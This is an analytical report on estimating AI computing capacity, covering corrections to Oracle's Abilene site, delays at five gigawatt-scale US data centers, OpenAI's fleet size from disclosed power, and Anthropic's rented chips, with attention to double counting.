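The power estimate for March 2026 has fallen even further, from 590 MW to 206 MW. The old figure included two idle buildings. Epoch AI had also labeled it as IT power, but it was probably facility power. Epoch AI's data center methodology gives 147 MW of facility power per building, or 588 MW for four. Each building has only 103 MW of IT power.

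This correction changes the earlier checks on CoreWeave and Meta. Abilene had seemed to need 2,900 watts per GPU, which suggested that it had unused power and that CoreWeave's newest sites might too. With 103 MW for 50,000 GPUs, the figure is 2,060 watts, close to the 2,080 expected for the B200. The site's ratio rises from 864 to about 1,237 H100e per megawatt. At the new ratio, the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025 could support 606,000 H100e, 14 percent more than the estimate from Epoch AI's model instead of a fifth less. The growth of Meta's running fleet that year would need 0.94 GW instead of 1.34 GW, much closer to the gigawatt Zuckerberg promised.

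### Abilene in December 2026

Epoch AI now lists all eight buildings as running, with 1.019 million H100e and 824 MW of IT power, but Oracle has confirmed only six. In March, Building 8 was at a similar stage of construction to Building 3 seven months before Building 3 started running, so Epoch AI estimated that the last two buildings would start seven months after March. Its most recent satellite image is from July.

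The "current" total for Abilene includes a forecast whose date has passed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatically generated list of changes, added the last 255,000 H100e on November 1, the date Epoch AI had projected in a dataset from around June. No new observation of the last two buildings prompted the change. The confirmed count is about 300,000 GPUs, or 764,000 H100e.

Oracle will probably still deliver all 400,000 chips. DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas* cites a Financial Times report that the site would be fully operational by mid-2026, but by mid-June Oracle had delivered less than half of it. Oracle then expected to deliver another 35 percent of the site within 90 days and the rest in the following quarter, Converge Digest reported. That would have brought the total to 77 percent in early September, and Oracle reached 75 percent.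 On its September call, however, it gave no date for the last two buildings.

The type of chip also changed between the order and the installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 302,000 of the GPUs are B300s, not the B200s in a GB200. This doesn't change the site's H100e, because Epoch gives both chips the same weight.

Oracle's totals for the whole company are harder to convert into chips. Oracle said it delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to all its AI cloud customers between the end of May and its September report, and Magouyrk put their capacity at 850 MW. Abilene's 131,000 GPUs would have used about 270 MW of that. The remaining 580 MW is about 3,400 watts for each of the other GPUs, far above the 2,258 watts of IT power that a B300 needs. Oracle may have used IT power for Abilene and facility power for the company total. Dividing the 850 MW by Abilene's 2,060 watts per GPU would give 413,000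 GPUs, over a third more than the 300,000 that Oracle reported.

These deliveries may also include chips that Oracle doesn't own. Oracle said that by June 2026 it had signed $75 billion of contracts in which customers either paid in advance or supplied their own hardware. An analyst who treated every GPU Oracle delivers as Oracle's own could count the customer-owned ones twice.

### Orders counted too early

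An analyst who counted all 400,000 reported GB200s as running at the end of 2025 would have credited Abilene with 1.01 million H100e, when the site had 255,000. The overcount of 757,000 H100e equals about 5 to 6 percent of the AI computing power running worldwide at that date.

Using the order to estimate Nvidia's total sales would cause a larger error. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025. If Oracle had bought all 1.01 million H100e that year, and nothing for its other sites, Nvidia would have sold 12.7 million to 14.5 million H100e, compared with about 9.5 million in the estimate based on revenue. Adding the order to a world total based on revenue would also count some chips twice, since that total already includes every chip Nvidia had shipped for Abilene.

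Google's order for 400,000 GB200s, placed by August 2024, shows the same problem a year earlier. The Information, cited by Epoch AI, reported that the order was worth about $15 billion, or $37,500 per GPU. That is a normal price, so the chip count is consistent with the order's value, unlike in Oracle's case. But Google can't have received the chips in 2024, because Nvidia's Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025 was only enough for about 300,000 GPUs across all its customers. Counting the order as chips Google already had at the end of 2024 would have more than tripled Epoch AI's estimate of Google's Nvidia chips, from 433,000 H100e to over 1.4 million.

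Google does not appear to have disclosed when the GB200s arrived. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2025, which implies that it bought roughly 860,000 H100e that year, including chips other than the GB200. The GB200 order alone was for 1.01 million H100e, so if Google took all of it, deliveries probably continued into 2026.

Buyers can also change an order before the chips ship, as some did when Blackwell racks overheated. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each originally ordered $10 billion or more of these racks. At $50,000 per GPU, that is at least 800,000 GPUs in total, or about 2 million H100e. No public figures seem to exist for how many of those racks the companies canceled, postponed or eventually received.

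Epoch AI still uses the orders as evidence that all four companies bought heavily from Nvidia in 2025, since $10 billion was about 5 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue that year. The cancellations weaken this argument, because an order that a buyer later cut no longer sets a minimum for that buyer's spending. But the companies probably bought other Nvidia chips too, including B300s and Hoppers, so a canceled rack order doesn't show that a company's total purchases fell. Epoch AI's estimated shares imply that even Amazon and Google each spent about $18 billion on Nvidia's products in 2025.

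### Five sites that were due to pass a gigawatt

Data centers can also reach capacity later than analysts forecast. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected the month in 2026 when each of five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's site pages now give IT power, so the table converts it to facility power by multiplying by the group's default ratios, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners. For Abilene, it uses the 147 MW per building. The slip is the time from the projected month to the month the site passed 1 GW.

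| Site | Projected month | Company's claim or reported plan | Observed, on Epoch AI's current dates | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January 2026 | About 500,000 chips running in October 2025 | By March 23, 2026, at 1,092 MW | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | February 2026 | A gigawatt running in January 2026 | Between April 6 and June 15, 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
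| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Operating since October 2025 | Not reached; 763 MW since June 14, 2026 | More than 8 months so far |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | 1 GW by 2026 | Not reached; about 811 MW at the end of November 2026 | More than 6 months so far |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | July 2026 | Fully operational by mid-2026 | By November 1, 2026, at 1,176 MW | 2 to 4 months |

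All five sites were late, by a median of two to four months. An average would be misleading because two of the sites still haven't reached 1 GW.

Most of the shortfall at Fayetteville comes from a lower estimate of the site's size. Microsoft's claim was accurate for part of the site. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reported that the facility began operating in October, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* also shows two of its four buildings running by mid-October. The other two began running in June 2026, about three months later than projected.

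With all four running, the site has 636 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI projects no further growth. Cooling and losses would have to add 57 percent for the site's total power to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI had called the site a borderline case from the start, and the shortfall is within the usual error of its power estimates, so the actual total could still be a gigawatt.

Prometheus is a clearer case of delay. The measuredai newsletter *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* gives its target as 1 GW by 2026. Based on the construction dates in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the site will pass 1 GW in July 2027 if cooling and losses add 20 percent to its IT power, or in January 2027 if they add 40 percent. The forecast would then have been wrong by 14 or 8 months, respectively.

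The site had to wait for power after its buildings looked finished. Five of Meta's weatherproof tents had complete roofs by January 18, 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they didn't start running until the end of November, more than ten months later, when a gas power plant was due to start. By default, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and operation, or longer if it can't see cooling or power equipment.

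Better evidence can change an estimate substantially. In an infrared drone video from August 31, the roof vents of four tents in another group glowed with heat, while those of two others did not. Turbines with 69 percent of the adjacent power plant's capacity were running, close to the two-thirds share of tents that were warm. Epoch AI's dataset from around June put the site at 760,000 H100e in late May, but Epoch AI has since cut the figure for that month to 419,000.

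The other observed dates are less direct. Amazon's design has no large outdoor cooling units, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses the construction times of similar buildings to date the ones that took the site past 1 GW. Epoch AI expected the site to be the first to reach a gigawatt, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to datacenterrichness in *Data Centers 2026*.

That newsletter describes the threshold as a gigawatt of IT power, but Epoch AI's forecast was for facility power. The mistake changes the results considerably. Measured by IT power, New Carlisle passed a gigawatt only in October 2026 and Colossus 2 between June and December. Prometheus would reach a gigawatt in July 2028, and Abilene and Fayetteville would never reach it under current plans.

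The five sites are a small sample of very large US data centers, and the forecasts all came from one group in a single month. The same group also checked the outcomes, so an error in its method could affect both the forecast dates and the recorded ones. The other evidence doesn't include a broad study of data center delays, but some of it supports the same conclusion. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site to start in March 2026 and the whole site to be running by September 2027. It later dated the first phase to April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now puts completion in the second quarter of 2028.

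Newer forecasts have had mixed results. Around June 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 H100e that month, but it now expects this in October. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e on July 1, and now thinks the site reached that level two weeks earlier. In November 2025, it forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, which also looks right, since it now lists the site at 1.475 million.

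Oracle reports a better delivery record than the five sites suggest. In March 2026, Oracle wrote that it had committed more than 400 MW for the quarter and delivered 90 percent of it on time or early. This covers more than one site, but Oracle did not say when it made the commitments. A date set a few weeks before handover is much easier to meet than one set when construction begins. Three months later, Oracle expected to deliver close to 1 GW in the following quarter, and it delivered 850 MW.

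## OpenAI: a million GPUs and 1.9 gigawatts

In July 2025 OpenAI, the tenant at Abilene, stated the computing power it uses as a number of GPUs. Six months later it gave its capacity in gigawatts, which analysts can use to test the earlier figure.

Sam Altman posted on July 20, 2025 that OpenAI would "cross well over 1 million GPUs brought online by the end of this year", as quoted in the Tom's Guide article *Why OpenAI wants 100 million GPUs*. He joked that his team should work out how to multiply that by 100, and some news outlets presented the joke as a goal in their headlines. At the 2,090 watts that a GB200 needs, 100 million GPUs would use 209 GW.

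Altman could have meant that OpenAI would have more than a million GPUs in total by December, or that it would add that many during 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is dreaming of running 100 million GPUs* took him to mean the total and said that a million GPUs put OpenAI far ahead of its rivals, although Zuckerberg had already promised that Meta would have more than 1.3 million by the same date.

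### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's computing capacity at 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. No other leading AI developer has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

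Friar does not say whether the figures are averages or year-end levels. Epoch AI treats them as year-end levels, which is probably right because Friar compares them with annualized revenue, a measure of how fast a company is earning money at one moment.

The older figures are imprecise because of rounding. A reported capacity of 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so the 9.5-fold growth that Friar reports over two years could have been as low as 7-fold or as high as 13-fold. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart to look for more exact values, but their heights matched the rounded numbers.

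To convert the 1.9 GW into H100e, Epoch AI first estimates how much IT power OpenAI actually had. It allows for rounding, mistakes in OpenAI's total, and a 10 percent chance that OpenAI meant facility power. The result is 1,950 MW, with a 90 percent range of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

Epoch AI then estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI used mainly Nvidia chips in 2025 and mostly rents them on long contracts, so chips from earlier years stay in its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that each year's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling outside China, an assumption it also makes for CoreWeave.

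Epoch AI treats the power figure as capacity already in use, so the deployment lag affects only the mix of chips. If the lag is longer, more of the chips added in 2025 were Hoppers, which do less computing per watt than Blackwells. Uncertainty about the lag alone moves the estimate by about 16 or 17 percent in either direction.

Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The last column shows the central estimates divided by the disclosed power.

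| End of year | Power disclosed by OpenAI | Epoch AI's estimate (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 916 |

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, much faster than its electrical power. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest to run its models for users.

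These figures probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Epoch AI estimates that including them could raise the figures by up to about 25 percent.

### A check from cloud spending

OpenAI's spending gives a second estimate:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If its spending grew steadily, it reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that pays for roughly 1.64 million H100e, which is also the central estimate of Epoch AI's spending model, with a 90 percent range of 1.14 million to 2.41 million.

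The price is the weakest part of this check. SemiAnalysis found that large rentals cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. At those prices, the same spending would pay for 1.7 million to 2.1 million H100e. OpenAI may have been paying more under older contracts.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The spending model gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power model. OpenAI's fleet therefore roughly tripled during 2025 under the spending model, compared with about 4.5-fold growth under the power model. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, whereas the spending model requires guessing how spending rose within each year.

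### Testing the million GPUs

The estimate of 1.74 million H100e does not show how many GPUs OpenAI was using. The rough count that follows uses inputs published by Epoch AI, but the count is not Epoch AI's own. The inputs are 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, 1,453 watts of IT power per Hopper and 2,090 watts per Blackwell. The Hopper wattage is close to the 1,472 watts derived from CoreWeave's prospectus.

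average power per GPU = (1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W) ÷ 2.48 = 1,710 W

GPUs in the whole fleet = 1.9 GW ÷ 1,710 W = 1.11 million

maximum GPUs added in 2025 = (1.9 GW − 0.6 GW) ÷ 1,453 W = 895,000

Altman's claim therefore fits the whole fleet but not the year's additions, and "well over" a million slightly overstated even the whole fleet. The last line assumes that OpenAI added only Hoppers, which need less power than Blackwells. OpenAI also added many Blackwells, so the real number added was probably nearer 700,000.

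The calculation assumes that OpenAI's gigawatts are year-end IT power, that the company used only Hoppers and Blackwells, and that it retired no chips during 2025. The exact mix of chips matters little. Assuming the 0.6 GW from 2024 was all Hoppers, the fleet would have reached 1.03 million GPUs if OpenAI added only Blackwells in 2025, or 1.31 million if it added only Hoppers. Including older A100s would raise the count slightly, because each needs only about 926 watts.

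Whether the 1.9 GW was facility power or IT power matters more. If it was facility power, the fleet had only 650,000 to 1.01 million GPUs, depending on the PUE, and Altman's forecast was wrong or only just right. His post is therefore evidence that OpenAI meant IT power, but only weak evidence, because he was predicting the fleet's size five months ahead.

Crusoe's count of 50,000 GPUs per building at Abilene refers to packages, and OpenAI probably counted the same way. If Altman instead counted dies, as Nvidia was doing at the time, the whole fleet would come to about 1.56 million and the year's additions to 1.15 million, and his claim would fit either figure.

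OpenAI's 1.9 GW of IT power gives a tighter estimate of its computing power than even an exact GPU count would. A count of 1.11 million GPUs would mean 1.11 million H100e if they were all H100s and 2.81 million if they were all GB200s. The range for 1.9 GW is narrower, from 1.31 million to 2.30 million H100e, because faster chips also need more electricity, so fewer of them can run on the same supply.

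### Why OpenAI's chips add nothing to the world total

OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, which Friar describes as "partnering rather than owning". Its main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A world total based on Nvidia's revenue already includes the Nvidia chips these companies bought.

Nvidia's annual report points to the same arrangement. According to the report, one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

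The roughly 16 million H100 equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025 already include OpenAI's 1.74 million, so adding OpenAI's figure to the total would overstate it by 11 percent.

OpenAI's figure helps estimate how the world's computing power is divided among its users. It implies OpenAI had 11 to 15 percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, depending on the deployment lag. Epoch AI's central estimates put OpenAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, though the two ranges overlap too much to be sure. The figure also sets a minimum for OpenAI's suppliers, which together must have been running at least as many chips as OpenAI was renting from them.

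### The agreement with Nvidia

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced agreements with Nvidia and AMD for a combined 16 GW, more than eight times the capacity it had at the end of that year. That much power could run about 7.7 million GB200 GPUs, or 19.4 million H100e. This is almost as many as the 20 million H100e that all sellers had delivered by the end of 2025, so counting the agreements as existing chips would nearly double the world total.

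The larger of the two, with Nvidia, began as a letter of intent, which normally leaves the binding terms for later. OpenAI (2025) announced it would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, containing "millions of GPUs". Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use. The two companies still had to finalize the details.

Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The smaller investment does not necessarily mean that OpenAI will use fewer Nvidia chips, because OpenAI can also pay for computing with its revenue or other investors' money.

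The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, using Nvidia's Rubin chips. In June, Tech Times still expected Rubin shipments to OpenAI that fall. But Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July, so it and the cloud companies had about five months to deliver and install a gigawatt of the new chips. At the GB200's power needs, a gigawatt would run about 478,000 GPUs. No public figure seems to exist for how much of this gigawatt was running by early December.

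A newer agreement has a later schedule. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI agreed to secure up to about 8 GW at a complex in Pike County, Ohio, with the first 800 MW expected by 2028. Hess's *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (2026) reports that OpenAI will lease the campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank business, and that Nvidia will be the only chip supplier. It is unclear whether this capacity counts towards the original 10 GW, so adding the two agreements could count the same future chips twice.

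Nvidia is also supporting the Ohio project with a guarantee of up to $105 billion. According to Dina (2026), *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, the guarantee covers the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. Treating it as a chip order and dividing it by $50,000 per GPU would give a false count of 2.1 million GPUs ordered.

### The agreement with AMD

OpenAI and AMD made a firmer commitment in October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) called a "definitive agreement" to deploy 6 GW of AMD GPUs, starting with 1 GW of the MI450 series. Deployment of that first gigawatt was "set to begin" in the second half of 2026, whereas the Nvidia announcement was for a whole gigawatt to be deployed in the same period.

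AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. According to a regulatory filing by AMD, OpenAI earns the first part of the warrant once AMD has delivered the first gigawatt, and purchases by approved third parties count towards that gigawatt. OpenAI earns the rest as purchases rise to 6 GW, if AMD's share price also reaches certain targets and OpenAI meets technical and commercial milestones. The warrant gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep buying, though the announcement includes no deadline for the full 6 GW and no penalty for stopping early.

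If AMD reports that OpenAI has earned the first part of the warrant, analysts will know that AMD has delivered a gigawatt of GPUs, but not whether all of them are running.

In July 2026, OpenAI expected to start bringing AMD's Helios racks, each with 72 GPUs, online in the fourth quarter, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). On November 3, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, named OpenAI among the customers that had brought their first Helios racks online, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). OpenAI met its start date, if bringing the first racks online counts as starting, but Su gave no number of racks or gigawatts.

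AMD's revenue shows that it had not delivered the full gigawatt by the end of September. The company began shipping these GPUs in volume only in the third quarter, when its data center revenue was $8.5 billion, according to Kovar. That figure includes general-purpose processors and sales to all other customers. Epoch AI assumes that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt. Even if AMD received only half of that, the first gigawatt would have brought in $13 billion.

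Most of the 6 GW will come much later. AMD's customers together plan to deploy roughly 3 GW in 2027, so OpenAI is unlikely to reach 6 GW before 2028.

According to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026), TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD chips, agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of capacity for six years. The first capacity is due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. The 457 MW is part of the 6 GW agreement, so adding it to that total would count it twice.

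### The agreement with Broadcom

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to deploy 10 GW of chips that they design together. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the agreement as a $10 billion partnership, but that can't be the price of the whole plan, because at $26 billion per gigawatt it would pay for less than 0.4 GW.

*The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) announced the first measured performance results from Jalapeño, which is probably the first of these chips, so OpenAI had working hardware by August 2026. According to Kovar, Su said in November that OpenAI had chosen AMD's general-purpose processors to run alongside its first custom accelerators. Neither statement shows how many of the new chips OpenAI was using.

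### OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2026

OpenAI's spending plans are a better guide than these agreements to its computing power in December 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI suggests, without making a formal forecast, that OpenAI's computing power will more than triple if newer chips provide more computing per dollar.

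Tripling the estimate for 2025 gives about 5.2 million H100e. That would be roughly 13 percent of the 39 million H100e likely to be running worldwide at the end of December, close to OpenAI's share a year earlier.

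## Anthropic: chips announced by both tenant and owner

Anthropic also rents nearly all the chips it uses, and both it and the chips' owners announce them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the company's S-1 registration statement that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Even if it had spent all of that on GPUs at $50,000 each, it would have bought fewer than 10,000. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

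The table lists its main chip announcements and the owner of each group of chips.

| Announced | What Anthropic would use | Stage at the time | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Up to one million Google TPUs | Planned for 2026 | Google, or a leasing company for those Broadcom sells |
| October 2025 | "Hundreds of thousands" of chips in Amazon's Project Rainier | Partly running | Amazon |
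| April 2026 | Multiple gigawatts of newer TPUs | Contracted, starting in 2027 | Not stated |
| May 2026 | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs | Running | SpaceX |
| June 2026 | About 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | Available in steps during May and June | SpaceX, with outside investors at Colossus 2 |

Some of these announcements overlap. The 325,000 GPUs announced in June include the 220,000 announced in May, so adding the two figures would give 545,000, an overcount of about two-thirds.

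### One million TPUs

In October 2025, Anthropic's post *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* announced a plan to use "up to one million TPUs" and bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) wrote that Anthropic would "have access to" the chips. "Up to" gives a maximum but no minimum, and "access" suggests renting. Neither company mentioned an order for chips, so the announcement did not justify adding a million TPUs to the estimate of any company's fleet.

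Firmer numbers came from Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom reported $21 billion of orders from Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026. In March 2026, its chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic that year. A TPUv7, the current model, has a rating of 960 watts and needs about 1,700 watts of IT power, including its share of other equipment:

TPUs = 1 GW ÷ 1,700 W = 588,000, or roughly 600,000

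At about 2.3 H100e each, that is 1.4 million H100e.

The conversion assumes that Tan meant IT power. If he was adding up the ratings of the chips alone, a gigawatt would mean 1.04 million TPUs, but the price makes this unlikely. Those chips would need about 1.8 GW of IT power, so the $21 billion in orders would come to $12 billion per gigawatt, less than half the $26 billion that Epoch AI assumes for servers and networking. With 600,000 chips, the price is $21 billion per gigawatt, which is much closer. This check works only if the orders and the gigawatt refer to the same chips.

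Estimating the number of chips from the order's value can also give too high a count. Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on about 2 million TPUs in 2025, a little over $6,000 each. At that price, Anthropic's $21 billion would buy more than 3 million. But Anthropic's orders work out to about $35,000 per TPU, probably because the price covers complete racks.

The 600,000 TPUs are probably part of the million announced in October. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes the gigawatt for 2026 as part of the October agreement. A million TPUv7s would need about 1.7 GW, which fits "well over a gigawatt". If the million includes the 600,000, up to 400,000 would be left for Anthropic to rent from Google. Neither company appears to have confirmed this split.

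Little is known about deliveries. Broadcom's managers discussed Anthropic's orders in December 2025 without mentioning deliveries, so Epoch AI assumes there were few or none that year. In March, Tan said Broadcom was "off to a very good start", which suggests deliveries began in January. Epoch AI puts a loose upper limit of 250 MW, or about 147,000 chips, on the first quarter of deliveries. No later count seems to be public. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e to all its customers in the third quarter of 2026, so it could have filled Anthropic's order, but this total does not show how many went to Anthropic.

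Anthropic may not own these TPUs either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes AI XPV Platform, a company that borrows from investors, buys TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 GW of these systems. Broadcom, which sells the racks, supports $30 billion of that debt and so has a financial interest in them.

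Epoch AI's rule of crediting rented chips to the cloud company is hard to apply here, because AI XPV Platform legally owns the chips but is not a cloud company. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected to credit Anthropic with 10 to 20 percent of the year's TPU production. Crediting either Anthropic or the leasing company would be reasonable. But an analyst who assigned every TPU to Google, as Epoch AI did through 2025, and then added 600,000 TPUs for Anthropic would count 1.4 million H100e twice.

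The financing can be double counted too. The S-1's exhibits include $42 billion of Broadcom notes that help pay Anthropic's chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Adding the notes to the $21 billion of orders and the $34.5 billion of debt gives $97.5 billion, enough for 2.8 million TPUs at $35,000 each, but some of this money is probably paying for the same racks at different stages.

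Under another plan in the S-1, Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease computing capacity for $125.2 billion over five years, while outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as Anthropic "essentially standing up its own data centers", which suggests more ownership than the plan involves.

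In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced multiple gigawatts of further TPU capacity. Broadcom's filing gives the amount as about 3.5 GW, in addition to the gigawatt for 2026. The new capacity starts in 2027, so it doesn't belong in a count of chips for 2026.

### Trainium chips at Project Rainier

Amazon owns the Trainium chips in Project Rainier, a group of data centers it built for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, Amazon reported deploying 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total by early 2026. These chips are equivalent to about 920,000 H100s and need around 1.2 GW of IT power, at 871 watts per chip.

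Epoch AI estimates that the largest Rainier site, the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. That is about half of the chips Amazon reported a few weeks later. In October, Amazon had claimed that about 500,000 were running there, so the estimate implies that it added roughly 200,000 in two months. Anthropic's October post gave only "hundreds of thousands of AI chips" across several sites, which is consistent with the year-end estimate but would also be consistent with 300,000 or 900,000 chips. The post set no target for December.

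Amazon also has a data center in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. At least one analyst thinks it holds Trainium chips for Anthropic. If the chips are all Trainium2s, there are about 305,000 of them. That would bring Anthropic's total at the two sites to around a million, or 72 percent of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. Epoch AI thinks it likely, but not certain, that Anthropic is the Mississippi site's only user.

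Amazon's count of 1.4 million already includes all of these chips. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes Amazon's newer agreement with Anthropic, for up to 5 GW, as new capacity, though this figure is again only a maximum.

### SpaceX's chips and their two tenants

When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, xAI had already been including the site's chips in its own announcements for almost two years. The chips had also been part of SpaceX's fleet since its merger with xAI. A list with separate entries for xAI, SpaceX and Anthropic could therefore count the same GPUs three times. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner and assumes that Anthropic started using the site on June 1.

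SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 extended the arrangement to Colossus 2. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the prospectus as giving Anthropic about 325,000 GPUs across both sites for $1.25 billion a month. Subtracting the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 leaves about 95,000 at Colossus 2. That site has only Blackwells, so these are equivalent to about 240,000 H100e. The prospectus described capacity that SpaceX would make available in steps during May and June, although The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO* reported that SpaceX "supplies" the 325,000 chips.

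Anthropic's S-1 of October describes a much larger deal. Anthropic was to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, and delivery was expected in December. Cape Fear Advisors' account of the new terms gives no chip count. At June's average price per GPU, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 GPUs. SpaceX probably had only about 780,000 at the two sites in early December, so the price per GPU must have risen unless SpaceX was about to install many more.

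Google's rental from SpaceX is a better basis for estimating the price of the added chips. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,360 per GPU. If Anthropic paid the same rate for any chips it added after June, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 221,000 GPUs, for a total of roughly 546,000. SpaceX could supply that many as well as Google's 110,000. The estimate is rough because the new prices are unknown.

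SpaceX's accounts suggest that Anthropic was using more than the June amount by the third quarter. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $1.68 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This was more than the full June fee but well below $3.1 billion, which is consistent with capacity still being added.

The reported value of the deal also grew with each disclosure. The terms in SpaceX's filing added up to about $45 billion. Reuters then found a figure of $84.5 billion in a confidential draft of Anthropic's S-1, as reported by 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, and the public version gave up to $120.5 billion. All three figures describe the same deal, so adding them together would more than double its value. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic left, the chips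 would have a new user but the same owner.

### Google's rental from SpaceX

Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company, yet it rents GPUs from SpaceX. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that a SpaceX filing of June 5 sets the fee at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or $30.4 billion over 33 months. A Google spokesperson called the deal "bridge capacity" for a Gemini product, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*.

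SpaceX had to make the GPUs available by September 30. According to Particle.news' *SpaceX Files $920 Million‑a‑Month Google GPU Lease Ahead of IPO*, it had a one-month grace period if it was late, after which Google could end the contract or the fee could fall in proportion. Neither company appears to have announced whether SpaceX met the deadline.

Accounts of the exit terms are harder to reconcile. Chowdhry writes in *SpaceX* that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first year. SpaceX's August report to investors describes its cloud agreements in general as having an initial period of "a number of months". That could mean twelve, but Anthropic's initial period under the June terms was only three.

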